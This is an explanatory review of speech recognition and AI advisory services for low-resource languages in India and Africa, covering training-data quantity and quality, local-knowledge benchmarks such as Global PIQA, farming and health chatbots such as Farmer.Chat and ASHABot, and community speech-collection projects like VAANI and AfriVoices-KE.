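Average accuracy for a language hides differences between its speakers. In *Voice of India*, Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues (2026) collected unscripted phone calls from 36,691 people in 15 Indian languages and found that accuracy varied between districts. Recording more speakers can help a recogniser with unfamiliar accents. *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness* (2025) varied the number of speakers and the time each one spoke separately. According to Banga and colleagues' summary, a recogniser coped better with new accents when the same total hours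 came from more speakers. Ten hours from one fluent reader may therefore be much less useful than an hour each from ten people.

Age probably matters too, because elders may have weaker voices and use words that younger people have dropped. Its effect is hard to measure in small languages. Several languages in *WaxalNet* have too few speakers in the test recordings to separate the effect of age from other differences between speakers.

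Code-switching can cause errors when a decoder predicts the next word. In *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026) give the example of a speaker in Nairobi who mixes Swahili and English. A model trained mainly on single-language text assigns the mixture a low probability, so it may replace a correct word with a more predictable one. They infer this from how such models work and do not measure it.

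Background noise may matter less than people expect. Keren and colleagues sorted recordings by estimated noise and found that errors rose sharply only in the noisiest 1%. In the next noisiest 4%, the average character error rate of Meta's model with a decoder was no higher than 10%, even for languages with little training speech. Other voices can still cause recognition to fail. ICTworks, a website on technology in international development, describes a trial in Kenya in which recognition failed completely because a neighbour was speaking French while a shopkeeper recorded his sales. In *Why the data behind voice technology matters*, CLEAR Global replied to such criticism of voice services by blaming missing language data rather than the use of voice. More data would help a system recognise the shopkeeper's words, but the system would still have to ignore his neighbour's.

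Cheap microphones and phone lines remove part of the sound. Developers can prepare for this by deliberately degrading some training recordings. In *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?*, Akera, Nafula and colleagues (2025) reduced 5% of theirs to telephone quality, but they don't report how much it helped. Microsoft's *Paza*, a set of speech recognisers for six Kenyan languages, was tested with farmers on everyday phones, which is a more direct check of how well recognisers handle phone audio.

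Adding speech about a specialist subject to the training data can greatly reduce recognition errors on that subject. Muchai, Chege and colleagues (2026), in *How Architecture, Typology, and Adaptation Strategies Shape ASR for Low-Resource African Languages*, trained three models on 200 hours of general Kikuyu speech and then added 38 hours about farming. The character error rate on farming speech fell by as much as 83% for Phi-4, a Microsoft model with a language model as its decoder, and by as much as 70% for Whisper on farming recordings from a separate source. MMS, an earlier Meta recogniser, improved on recordings from the same source as the new training data, but its error rate on the separate set rose from 32% to 56%. The researchers had trained only a small add-on to MMS, which may have learned features specific to one collection of recordings instead of the words for crops and pests.

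*Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for Adolescent Health* (2026), a study of health advice for young people in Ghana, also concludes that the main shortage in Twi, Dagbani and Ewe is of checked recordings on the subject, rather than of better models or computing power.

### Error rates from one hour to 1,400

Akera and colleagues at the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI ran one of the clearest experiments on how the amount of training speech affects recognition. They trained separate copies of Whisper on different amounts of Kinyarwanda speech about health, farming, government, education and finance, and tested each copy on the same 1,000 recordings.

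| Hours of training speech | Word error rate | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.4% | 25.4% |
| 1 | 47.6% | 17.0% |
| 50 | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| 100 | 10.9% | 2.8% |
| 150 | 10.2% | 2.6% |
| 200 | 9.8% | 2.6% |
| 500 | 8.2% | 2.2% |
| 1,000 | 7.7% | 2.0% |
| About 1,400 | 7.1% | 1.9% |

One hour of speech reduced letter errors but not word errors. The first 50 hours cut the word error rate by 32 points, the next 150 by 2.7, and the last 1,200 by another 2.7. The curve bends sharply somewhere between 1 and 50 hours and then keeps falling slowly, but the study has no measurements between those two points to show where the bend occurs.

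Banga and colleagues cite a rule from Whisper's original training, in which a language's word error rate halved with every sixteen-fold increase in its hours of audio. In symbols,

$$\mathrm{WER}(h) \propto h^{-1/4}$$

where *h* is the number of hours, so each doubling should cut errors by about 16%. Fine-tuning on Kinyarwanda brought less than that. Going from 50 to 100 hours cut errors by 13%, from 100 to 200 by 10%, and from 500 to 1,000 by only 7%.

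Fifty hours is not a safe target for every language. The Kinyarwanda recordings were clean, with one speaker at a time. When the same team trained Whisper on about 270 hours of Kikuyu, the average word error rate was 30.3%, more than twice the Kinyarwanda figure at 50 hours.

Muchai and colleagues tracked the error rates of MMS and Phi-4 as the models trained on up to 450 hours of speech in each of six languages. Between 150 and 450 hours, the average character error rate fell by only 0.7 points for MMS but by 4.4 points for Phi-4. Phi-4's error rate fell from 26% to 17% in Dholuo but rose from 21% to 26% in Swahili. The researchers suggest 150 to 200 hours as an initial target for models like MMS. That advice rests partly on repeated audio, because they count the hours a model has processed, and four of the six languages had fewer than 450 hours of recordings. Maasai had 235.5 hours, so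 its later results must include second passes over the same speech, which would make the improvement smaller. Only Dholuo and Kikuyu had enough recordings to reach 450 hours without repetition, and MMS's error rate still fell by just one point in those languages.

Small collections can be enough for some purposes. Keren and colleagues fine-tuned separate models for 11 languages, using 5 to 10 hours of speech for each. A medium-sized model reached a character error rate of 1.6% in Puno Quechua, a language of the Peruvian highlands, with 9.9 hours. In Eloyi, a Nigerian language, the error rate for a model of that size was still 29.7% with 7.6 hours. Even the smallest fine-tuned models often made fewer errors than Meta's largest general model. In Ahlon, spoken in Togo, fine-tuning on 7.2 hours cut the small model's character error rate from 44.3% to 18.8%, compared with 24.3% for Meta's largest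 model.

Starting from a related language makes a small collection of recordings more useful. MMS had no add-on for Maasai or Kalenjin, so Muchai and colleagues began with those for Samburu, which Maasai speakers can understand, and Sabaot, a variety of Kalenjin. This lowered character error rates by 6% to 20% compared with starting from nothing. Olufemi and colleagues' poor results with other languages are consistent with this, since their models had no recordings in the language they were tested on.

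### What poor transcripts cost

A speech recogniser trained on wrong transcripts learns wrong spellings. Banga and colleagues estimated the effect by training two versions of Whisper, each on 1,000 hours of the same kind of conversation. The first used transcripts made by a single person, and the second used transcripts that had gone through five rounds of correction and checking. The second version made between 10% and 39% fewer errors in Hindi, Tamil and Telugu. Increasing the carefully prepared data from 1,000 to about 3,500 hours cut errors by 11% to 14% on one test of spontaneous speech and by 21% to 25% on an older group of tests that used mostly read speech. In Telugu, better preparation reduced errors more than this increase in data did.

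But the checked transcripts weren't the only reason for this result. Banga and colleagues also chose each corpus from a pool about ten times as large, leaving out unsuitable recordings and favouring clips with rare words. A village project with 50 hours of recordings can't discard nine-tenths of them. The researchers also have an interest in the result, because they work for Voice Arena, which collects speech in this way.

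Faulty reference transcripts in the test data distort measured error rates. Akera and colleagues examined 2,187 Kikuyu test clips with word error rates of 40% or more, and a program flagged noisy or unclear reference transcripts in 38.6% of them. The true share of faulty references may be lower, because the program also flagged very short transcripts with many errors, where a single mistake has a large effect. Even so, some of the Kikuyu model's apparent mistakes were probably correct words marked wrong.

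Imperfect transcripts can be better than none when people can't check every recording. In *Building Community-Centred NLP Resources for Puno Quechua* (2026), people had validated only 14.7% of the spontaneous recordings. Adding automatic transcripts sharply reduced errors on spontaneous speech. Further pretraining on untranscribed Quechua also cut one model's error rate on scripted speech from 2.06% to 1.19%. All the models did worse on recordings from outside the collection.

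### Scripted or spontaneous recordings

No published experiment appears to have compared scripted and spontaneous speech fairly, by training the same model on equal hours of each in one language and then testing both versions on both kinds. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (2025) comes close, and reports that models needed more hours of training data for conversational speech than for read speech. But its read and conversational collections were in different languages, and it tested each model on the same style of speech used to train it, so a low error rate on read sentences doesn't show that a model will transcribe a phone call accurately.

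Speech recognition models trained on scripted speech do badly when people speak in a different style. Banga and colleagues compared their model with IndicWhisper, which was trained on about 10,700 hours of mostly read speech across several Indian languages. On tests drawn from the same sources as IndicWhisper's training data, the two models performed about equally in most languages. On spontaneous speech, IndicWhisper's error rate was above 32% in every language, while theirs was below 17%. Their model had more training data, about 3,500 hours per language, but IndicWhisper's good results on read speech suggest that quantity wasn't its main problem. Keren and colleagues found a similar effect in 13 languages that already had other recordings. Adding their newer, more natural speech to the training data lowered the character error rate on that kind of speech from 39.5% to 11.5%.

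Training on spontaneous speech makes models worse at recognizing read speech, but the loss is smaller than in the reverse case. After Olufemi and colleagues fine-tuned an Omnilingual model on picture descriptions, its average word error rate on read speech in six languages rose from 36.7% to 42.0%. That increase is acceptable for a service that answers phone calls, but might not be for one that transcribes news bulletins.

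Recording scripted speech also requires text, which many of these languages lack. The Kenyan project *AfriVoices-KE* (2026) found that one hour of validated scripted speech took 800 to 1,000 sentences. At that rate, fifty hours would take at least 40,000 sentences, more than some rural languages have in usable form.

### How accurate a service needs to be

Researchers set very different limits for an acceptable word error rate. Akera and colleagues call a rate below 13% practical, meaning good enough for a person to correct the transcripts. *How I Built ASR for Endangered Languages with a Spoken Dictionary* (2025) sets the limit for usable transcription at 25%. Both limits are developers' judgments, and neither is based on a trial in which people used the system for a task. Olufemi and colleagues, whose best models averaged 31.5%, say error rates are still too high for uses such as healthcare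 without further checks.

An average error rate is also a poor guide to how well a recogniser works for any one caller, because errors bunch together. If they fell at random, a recogniser with a word error rate of 10% would get a ten-word question entirely right only 35% of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup>). The Garo model, with a rate of 9.74%, transcribed more than 60% of its test clips perfectly. Akera and colleagues' Kikuyu model had a rate of 10% or less on 23% of clips and more than 50% on another 16%. If the bad clips come mostly from the same people, such as those with a distant dialect or an old phone, a service with a respectable average may be useless to them.

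The acceptable error rate also depends on the task. The system needs to recognize only one word when a caller chooses between "weather" and "prices", but a single missed "not" or misheard number can lead to a wrong answer to a question about a medicine. Cunningham and colleagues point out that pitch distinguishes words in Yoruba, so a transcript with the right letters but the wrong tones can lose the meaning. A better test would be to play callers' questions to the whole service and count how many get a correct answer, separately for each dialect and type of phone.

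## Missing local knowledge and its effects on advice and safety

A phone service can transcribe a question correctly and reply in fluent Hindi, yet still give advice that is wrong for the person who asked. A model learns facts from the same text that teaches it the language, and much of what farmers and nurses need to know about their own district never appears in that text. Cross-lingual transfer can fill some gaps, but the facts it supplies may describe a different place.

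### Following one question through a service

If a rice farmer in Bihar, in eastern India, asks how much urea to put on a paddy field, an AI service must interpret the words correctly before it can find an answer. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five AI services in Kenya and Bihar, most of which translate each question into English for the language model. Hindi speakers may spell the word for paddy *dhaan* or *dhan*, and two of the best translation systems sometimes translate it as "money". In another question, "mushroom" became "mosquitoes", and the farmer got an irrelevant answer.

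Local names can cause problems even when the translation is correct. *Unlocking AI's Potential in Agriculture* (2026) notes that fall armyworm, a caterpillar that eats maize, has different names in different regions, so a model may fail to link two reports of the same pest. According to Devex's *AI for agriculture*, the non-profit Digital Green links thousands of local crop names to a standard vocabulary for its advice app, Farmer.Chat. Local units can also be ambiguous. Many farmers in Bihar give the size of a plot in *katha*, which differs from place to place. If the model assumes a katha twice as large as the farmer's, it will recommend twice as much urea as the plot needs.

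A model may interpret a question correctly but answer it with facts that apply to a different place. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, report Digital Green's experience in four countries. The principles of plant nutrition carried over between them, but local experts had to supply information on pests, approved pesticides and planting calendars. Their example of good advice is to apply 120 kg of urea per hectare in two doses, 21 and 45 days after transplanting. A model trained on information about rice growing elsewhere may give a different dose or date, or just tell the farmer to apply fertiliser "appropriately".

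Some of the facts that good advice depends on are not in any document. Collis and colleagues point out that the right answer depends on what grew on the plot before, how much fertiliser it has already had and what the farmer can buy and afford. An extension worker, who advises farmers in person, would ask about these things. The same researchers list asking the user questions among the abilities that models still need to improve.

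Health questions raise similar problems. Suppose a pregnant woman tells a Hindi service that her *mama* bled for days after losing a tooth. *Mama* means her mother's brother, so she may carry haemophilia, which women can pass to their sons. The English translation "uncle" could also mean her father's brother, whose illness would matter much less. Even if the translation keeps the distinction, the model may recommend a test that is available in American hospitals but not in her district. There may also be no written record of which nearby clinic can treat a bleeding baby.

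### Tests that local speakers write

Translated exams rarely reveal gaps in local knowledge, because their questions also come from elsewhere. For *LAG-MMLU*, Etori, Kanepajs and colleagues (2025) translated 112 exam questions into Giriama, a language of coastal Kenya with about 700,000 speakers. One question was what kind of ocean Columbus sailed in 1492, according to a nursery rhyme. The answer is "blue", which rhymes with "two" in English, but the rhyme does not carry over to Giriama. The best of six models from 2024 scored 64.3% in Giriama and 87.5% in English, but a wrong answer about Columbus would reveal little about how well the model could help someone in Kenya.

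For *Global PIQA* (2025), more than 350 researchers wrote questions about everyday life, mostly in languages they speak themselves. The main part has 100 questions in each of 136 language varieties. Each question has two possible answers, and an ordinary speaker should know which is right. About 60% of them involve local food, customs or other features of the culture. One group spent a month adapting sentences it had heard from family and friends, and another read its questions aloud to parents and grandparents. A second part has 103 questions on more general topics, such as the properties of objects, each with four possible answers. Speakers checked the translations of these questions into 131 varieties.

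Some closed models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged more than 90% on both parts. In all but 12 of the 136 varieties, at least one model reached 90% on the local questions. Google's Gemma 4 31B, the best open model in the test, averaged 84.9% on the local questions and 82.4% on the translated ones. Its score on the translated questions was 88.1% for European languages but only 60.5% for sub-Saharan African ones.

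The two parts are hard to compare directly, because random guessing would score 50% on the local questions and 25% on the translated ones. A simple adjustment puts both on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100:

$$\text{adjusted score} = 100 \times \frac{s - c}{1 - c}$$

Here *s* is the share of correct answers and *c* is the share that guessing would get right. The table applies this to six languages in which the best model scored below 80% on at least one part.

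| Language | Best score, translated | Best score, local | Adjusted, translated | Adjusted, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingala | 92% | 72% | 89 | 44 |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95% | 76% | 93 | 52 |
| Urhobo | 66% | 89% | 55 | 78 |
| Isoko | 60% | 96% | 47 | 92 |
| Idoma | 37% | 75% | 16 | 50 |
| Ekpeye | 33% | 65% | 11 | 30 |

In Lingala and Malagasy, the models could evidently read the language but often didn't know the local answer. This gap is much larger after the adjustment than in the raw scores. The other four languages, all from Nigeria, show the reverse, perhaps partly because translation made the general questions harder. Urhobo has three basic colour words, so the translator had to adapt English words for blue and yellow, and Ekpeye has no words for north, south, east or west. The local questions may also be easier in some languages than in others, since each group wrote its own.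 With only 100 questions per language, a score of 72% could be off by about nine points in either direction by chance alone.

Other comparisons suggest that translated tests miss something. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) compared test scores with people's ratings of models in conversation. For Chinese, scores on an exam written in China correlated with those ratings at 0.68, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for two translated versions of an American exam. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) objects that this analysis did not account for some models being stronger at everything, which could explain part of the difference. It also cites MultiLoKo, a 2025 test in 31 languages, in which scores on local and translated questions differed by more than 20 points for some models and languages.

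*Afri-MCQA* (2026) has 7,500 question-and-answer pairs on African cultures, which native speakers wrote in 15 African languages and English. In some, the model must use its own words to answer a question about a picture. Open models got almost none of these right when the question was in an African language. In separate tests of language ability, the models did much worse in those languages than in English, so missing cultural knowledge was not the only cause of the wrong answers.

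### Checking answers about farming and health

Most *Global PIQA* contributors are language-technology researchers, and their questions cover common knowledge. Specialists need to check advice on pesticides or pregnancy. Singh and colleagues built an expert-checked test from questions that farmers had sent to Farmer.Chat. Experts corrected the answers to 11,966 questions, and a language model then split each corrected answer into separate facts, about nine on average. The test measures recall, the share of the experts' facts that appear in the tested model's answer, and precision, the share of the tested model's facts that match one of the experts'.

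GPT-4o had a recall of 28.5%, so it gave two or three of the nine facts. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 42.1%. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, had a precision of 94.2% but a recall of 13.4%, because it gave so few facts. Fine-tuning GPT-4o Mini on the experts' facts raised its recall from 26.2% to 50.3% and lowered its precision from 64.3% to 53.3%. The lower precision does not necessarily mean more false advice, because correct facts that the experts had left out also lower precision. Four agronomists preferred the fine-tuned model's answers on 203 of 308 questions.

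These models date from 2025 or earlier, and they answered from memory, without the documents the real Farmer.Chat supplies. The results therefore show how much local knowledge the models lacked, not how often the app is wrong.

Collis and colleagues got a more favourable result when they asked agronomists to rate models' answers to 114 farming questions in English. The agronomists rated all the models highly, with no significant differences between them. The two findings are compatible because an expert may not notice that a sensible answer omits a second dose, whereas checking the answer against a list of required facts will reveal the omission.

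The most encouraging results on health come from Rwanda. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) draws on 5,609 questions that 101 community health workers recorded in Kinyarwanda. Experts rated answers to about 500 of them on 11 criteria, including accuracy and understanding of the local context. Gemini 2 and GPT-4o averaged about 4.5 out of 5, and Gemini scored 0.83 points higher than Rwandan general practitioners. Answers in Kinyarwanda scored only 0.15 points lower on average than answers in English, although the experts rated different questions in each language.

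The Rwandan result shows that a model can give good local health advice in an African language, but the conditions were favourable. Nurses removed 1,534 unclear or incomplete questions and linguists corrected the transcripts, so the study did not test how the models handle bad recordings. The models' long, structured answers also seem to have impressed the raters more than the clinicians' short ones. Meditron, an open medical model, produced nothing usable in Kinyarwanda.

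Communities can also help decide what a test should measure. Local organisations and residents helped choose the questions and how to score the answers for Samiksha, a health test for India described in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Lalani and colleagues, 2025). Even when a doctor judges advice to be medically correct, the patient is better placed to judge whether she could follow it at home.

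### Supplying local documents

A developer can often improve a model's local advice without retraining it, by using retrieval-augmented generation. In this method, a program stores documents such as crop guides or clinic manuals, finds the passages closest in meaning to each question, and gives them to the model, which writes an answer from them. The model only has to explain the local facts in those passages, and an editor can correct an outdated fact by replacing a page.

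Ramjee, Meena and colleagues (2024), in *ASHABot*, show how well this can work. They built a Hindi chatbot on WhatsApp for India's ASHA workers, village health volunteers with three to four weeks of initial training. The first version had only the government's training manual, and it could not answer 76 of 197 common questions, mainly because the manual didn't cover them. The team added documents on those subjects and tested it again, then repeated the process. In a pilot, field workers asked 374 questions and judged the answers:

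| Result | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 273 | 73% |
| Accurate but incomplete | 17 | 5% |
| Inaccurate | 9 | 2% |
| "I don't know" | 75 | 20% |

Most of the remaining "I don't know" replies came from errors in translation and transcription, which suggests that the added documents had filled most of the gaps. The software translated "ASHA", the health workers' title, as "hope", which is what the word means in Hindi. It also transcribed *Antara*, the name of an injectable contraceptive, as "Anna". The team fixed such errors by giving the model both the Hindi question and its English translation, and by adding a short dictionary of wrongly transcribed terms.

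The documents themselves can be wrong. Three of the nine inaccurate answers came from inconsistencies in government-approved documents, such as different doses for the same medicine. Most teams in the five farming services collected dozens of sources, and some more than a hundred. Collis and colleagues found that getting permission to use these sources and checking them took a lot of work. Most of the good material was in English, and some of it left out important local crops. The program may also retrieve the wrong passage, and the model may add something that no passage supports.

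A system can ask people for facts that nobody has written down, which retrieval can't supply. When ASHABot has no answer, it forwards the question to several nurse-midwives, who supervise the ASHA workers, and sends back the answer most of them agree on. Once a doctor has approved the new information, it is added to the document collection. The nurse-midwives worried about the extra work and about who would be blamed for mistakes.

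Fine-tuning is another way to add local knowledge. HelpMum, a Nigerian health organisation, trained versions of Llama on more than 36,000 questions and answers about maternal health and 9,000 about vaccination. In *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare*, Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026), who work for HelpMum, compared its models with a small general one. They report that critical issues in the answers fell by 50% and that clinicians preferred the fine-tuned model's answer in 78% of cases. Singh and colleagues, who also chose fine-tuning, did not test it against retrieval, so their results do not show which method would help farmers more.

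### What happens when people use the services

Farmer.Chat has had more than a million downloads and 10 million questions, according to Devex. 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025) surveyed 450 randomly chosen Kenyan users by phone. Of these, 96% said their farming had improved, and 78% said their season had been "much better" because of the advice. The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the app's effect from that of good rain or high prices.

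In their satisfaction survey, the researchers also asked farmers what they had done after their last question and compared this with the advice the app had given. About two-thirds of those who remembered their question said they had acted on the reply, but only 49% of the actions matched the advice fully or partly. Some farmers may have misremembered, and others may have combined the app's advice with a neighbour's.

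The app's users are also unusual among farmers. Just over half had been to a university or polytechnic, and 72% were men. Text search was among the most useful features for 80% of users, and voice search for only 19%, although people who cannot read would need voice. Collis and colleagues summarise a broader survey of more than 800 users of the five services in Kenya and Bihar, which found that 30% had higher education. A third of the farmers said the information was not always easy to understand, and this was more common among those with less schooling. Half of the farmers who had not applied the advice said they could not get or afford what it required, a problem that more accurate answers would not solve.

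A registered randomised trial in Nakuru County, Kenya, should provide better evidence on Farmer.Chat (Abate, 2025, *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*). Half of the 600 villages in the trial get the app, and the study will measure farmers' knowledge, practices, harvests and income until March 2027. For now, the closest comparison is an earlier digital service in Odisha, India. *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 13,675 rice farmers, in which access to the service improved farmers' knowledge and led more of them to adopt recommended practices. A chatbot might do better because it answers individual questions, or worse because it can make things up.

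### Documented and predicted harm

Researchers have documented wrong answers much better than any injuries or losses those answers caused. The Farmer.Chat and ASHABot evaluations measure errors, satisfaction and reported actions, but not poisonings or wrong treatments. On 200 pesticide questions, Singh and colleagues found that about 3.2% of ordinary models' answers contradicted the experts, compared with 1.4% for their fine-tuned system. The difference is roughly six contradictions versus three, which is too few to be reliable. A wrong dose could do serious damage, but how often that happens is unknown, and a farmer who loses a crop may never tell the service.

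*The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded* (Olofsson, 2026) cites an investigation by Global Witness and Foxglove before Kenya's 2022 elections, which found that Facebook had approved advertisements in Swahili calling for ethnic violence. This is evidence that Facebook's checks failed, but Olofsson gives no evidence that the advertisements led to violence. The case also concerns content screening, not advice from a language model.

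Language models have safeguards meant to make them refuse dangerous requests, but developers test these in very few languages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, reports that most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 languages. Safety training outside English is rare and limited to a handful of languages with plenty of data. The brief finds emerging evidence that safeguards can be weaker in languages other than English, especially those with little data. It is not yet clear whether the weakness is in the models, the separate filters around them, or both.

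Automatic scoring can hide the problem. In a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, testers translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. In several of these languages, a language model's judgments of the answers differed substantially from those of human experts. A safety test in a rural language would therefore need speakers of that language to read the results. They would also need local knowledge, because a pesticide that is legal in one country may be banned in another. Olofsson mentions UbuntuGuard, a safety test for which 155 experts in six African countries wrote the questions. UbuntuGuard found that tests based on English overestimate how safe models are in other languages.

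Services can add protection that does not depend on the model's own safeguards. *MATRI* (2026) describes a maternal-health chatbot in India that answers high-risk questions with replies that experts wrote in advance. But the chatbot must first recognise that a question is urgent, which is harder if the patient uses a local word for a symptom.

The claim that AI speeds the loss of small languages is also a prediction. Collis and colleagues found it fairly easy to offer services in English, Hindi and Swahili, but performance in Gikuyu and Bhojpuri was often too poor to do so. A Bhojpuri speaker who gets useful answers only in Hindi has one more reason to use Hindi. If the same happens with schoolwork, messages and entertainment, parents may see less reason to teach their children Bhojpuri.

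People who ask an app about urea in Hindi may still speak Bhojpuri at home. Languages were losing speakers to schooling, migration and work long before chatbots existed, as the small share of Gonds who still speak Gondi shows. A decline after AI arrived would therefore not prove that AI caused it. The committee that closed the Greenlandic Wikipedia believed that bad machine-made text could harm the language, but it did not measure any change in how people spoke. A service that worked well in Bhojpuri could also give its speakers a new reason to use the language.

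## Recording and transcribing speech with rural communities

Before a phone service can work in Bhojpuri, somebody has to record Bhojpuri speakers and write down what they say. *VAANI*, an Indian project that records people district by district, has collected 31,255 hours of speech in 105 languages. This includes 482 hours of Bhojpuri, of which 25 have been transcribed. The Kenyan project *AfriVoices-KE* collected about 3,005 hours in five languages. Both projects had funding, university staff and detailed plans, so smaller projects are likely to run into the problems they had.

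### Choosing languages, places and dialects

The Kenyan team first chose five of the country's more than 60 languages: Kikuyu, Dholuo, Kalenjin, Maasai and Somali. It chose them because they represent the main language families and have many speakers. Even Maasai, the smallest of the five, has more than 2.1 million speakers in Kenya and Tanzania. This choice reaches many people for the money, but it leaves out the more than 50 Kenyan languages that have no public digital resources.

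The team also favoured varieties of Kalenjin and Somali that people hear on the radio or in the news. For Kalenjin, it recorded the Nandi and Kipsigis dialects, which account for 60% to 70% of speakers. All its Somali recordings are in the variety used as the written standard. A speech recogniser trained on these recordings may be less accurate for people who speak other dialects.

Quechua speakers have gone further in separating varieties. *Quechua Speech Datasets in Common Voice* (Huaman, Huaman and colleagues, 2025) describes 17 Quechua languages on Common Voice, Mozilla's public site for donating speech. Each has its own collection, because even an everyday expression such as "a lot" differs between neighbouring varieties. The drawback is that each collection starts with almost no data.

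The Indian project instead started by choosing places, picking 165 of India's roughly 800 districts to cover as many of the languages in the 2011 census as possible. It collected about 200 hours of speech in most of these districts. Speakers used whatever language they normally speak at home. In Kohima and Dimapur, two districts of Nagaland, they spoke 15 languages, while everyone in Chennai spoke the same language. With this method, a project can find languages it hadn't planned for, but it has little control over how much speech it collects in each.

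| Language | Districts | Hours recorded | Hours transcribed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 153 | 14,868 | 957 |
| Kannada | 18 | 2,245 | 151 |
| Chakma | 3 | 486 | 50 |
| Bhojpuri | 26 | 482 | 25 |
| Garo | 3 | 471 | 47 |
| Gondi | 3 | 9.6 | 0.3 |
| Awadhi | 9 | 8.9 | 0.3 |
| Paniya | 1 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

Hindi makes up almost half the collection, and 57 of the 105 languages have less than ten hours of audio. Only seven have at least 50 hours of transcribed speech, the amount that brought the word error rate in Kinyarwanda down to 12.5%. Garo is well represented because it is the main language in the districts where the project recorded it. Gondi, with about 2.7 million speakers, has 17 minutes of transcribed speech. Some of the millions of Awadhi speakers may have given their language as Hindi, which would inflate the Hindi total and lower the Awadhi one.

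### Finding speakers and gaining their trust

The Indian project paid three companies to collect the speech, and the companies hired coordinators in every district. Each coordinator travelled to an assigned place, signed people up and recorded them describing a few sample pictures. People could continue once the company's checkers had approved these trial recordings.

Each district needed at least 800 speakers, with equal numbers of men and women and an even spread of ages from 20 to 70. Nobody could contribute more than 15 minutes, so a company needed at least 800 people to reach its target of 200 hours. Speakers averaged about 12 minutes each, compared with 39 in Kenya. Coordinators also checked identity documents to confirm that speakers came from the area, and noted where they had lived and for how long.

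In Kenya, the team signed contracts with local organisers who spoke Swahili, English and the language they were recording. The organisers worked through mobilisers, often respected members of the community, who knew whom to invite. Many people still hesitated because they did not want to hand over the identity and phone numbers the project needed to pay them, and some doubted its intentions. Many also expected cash as soon as they finished recording, but the project paid only for speech that had passed its checks.

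The team says it overcame this distrust through mobilisers whom people already knew, partnerships with government offices, a clear explanation of payment at the start, and WhatsApp groups where people could ask questions after training. It did not test these measures separately. CLEAR Global's *6.3 Approaches to community engagement*, a chapter in the language non-profit's playbook for voice projects, gives similar advice based on work in north-eastern Nigeria. Contributors there took their questions first to experienced linguists called Language Leads. CLEAR Global also gave contributors mobile data and found that this increased participation.

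Projects that recruit speakers through the organisers' own contacts can start sooner but reach a narrower group. For *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a collection of Nigerian speech for translation systems, coordinators who worked in universities recruited mostly from their own campuses, communities, families and friends. Such a group is unlikely to include many farmers who left school early.

### Pictures, questions and sentences

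The Indian project used only pictures as prompts. Photographers took 1,700 to 2,000 new ones for each district, including some of places specific to that district. The pictures could not include people or logos, and they had to contain enough detail to talk about. Each speaker looked at a picture and spoke for 10 to 20 seconds about whatever came to mind. Picture prompts let people take part even if they cannot read or their language has no established spelling. The researchers also expected people to worry less about giving an acceptable answer than they would in an interview.

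Picture descriptions leave out some kinds of speech. Someone shown a photograph of a rice field may name the crop and the tools, but is unlikely to ask how much urea to apply or describe what happened last season. The Kenyan project used a wider range of prompts, with 5,469 pictures and 4,727 written questions or topics, including role plays, stories and conversations with customer services. Contributors spoke for up to 90 seconds. The team asked them not to repeat the question or begin with "In this photo", to avoid filling the collection with identical openings. The team also prepared 196 audio and video prompts, which would have suited people who can't read, but rarely used them because the files were too large for the available connections.

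The plan was for 40% of the Kenyan recordings to be about agriculture and food. Half the picture and text prompts covered this subject, and it made up about 37% of the final recordings. It accounted for 43% of the spontaneous speech but only 16% of the scripted speech, where news took up more hours. The team found it hard to collect suitable texts on technical subjects, whereas pictures needed no text.

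Scripted speech also uses up sentences quickly. CLEAR Global's *3.1 Designing your project* describes a pilot that aimed for 50 to 100 hours in each of three languages but found only about 1,500 usable sentences for Shuwa Arabic. The team let up to three people record each sentence, but at the Kenyan rate of 800 to 1,000 recordings per validated hour, that would give only about five hours. Linguists wrote more sentences, and the project finished with about 15 hours of Shuwa Arabic for speech recognition, according to CLEAR Global's *1.2 TWB Voice*. It reached its target in Hausa, with 58 hours, and in Kanuri, with 52.

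### Phones, networks and noise

The Kenyan team looked at existing recording platforms but built its own app, because it needed one that could handle both scripted and spontaneous speech, record each person's dialect and county, and track payments. More than 12,000 people used it. The app had several faults, all more likely to exclude a poor farmer than a student in Nairobi. Early versions loaded slowly, used a lot of mobile data and often crashed during registration or login. The app was also unreliable on older, cheaper phones, and weak rural networks interrupted uploads.

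The team recommends that future projects use an app that works well offline. Huaman and colleagues met similar barriers in Puno, in the Peruvian highlands, where internet access is expensive and many people have little experience with digital tools. They suggest combining online contributions with organised recording campaigns that bring phones, internet access and training to people. The NaijaS2ST team avoided building an app by having speakers record in Telegram, which many already had on their phones.

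Both large projects asked people to record in quiet places. The Indian project's rules prohibited background noise from television, kitchens, crying children, running water and loud birds, and required speakers to stay one to two feet from the microphone. The Kenyan app measured background noise before it let anyone submit a recording. Clean audio is easier to transcribe, but people who later call a service will often do so from noisy places.

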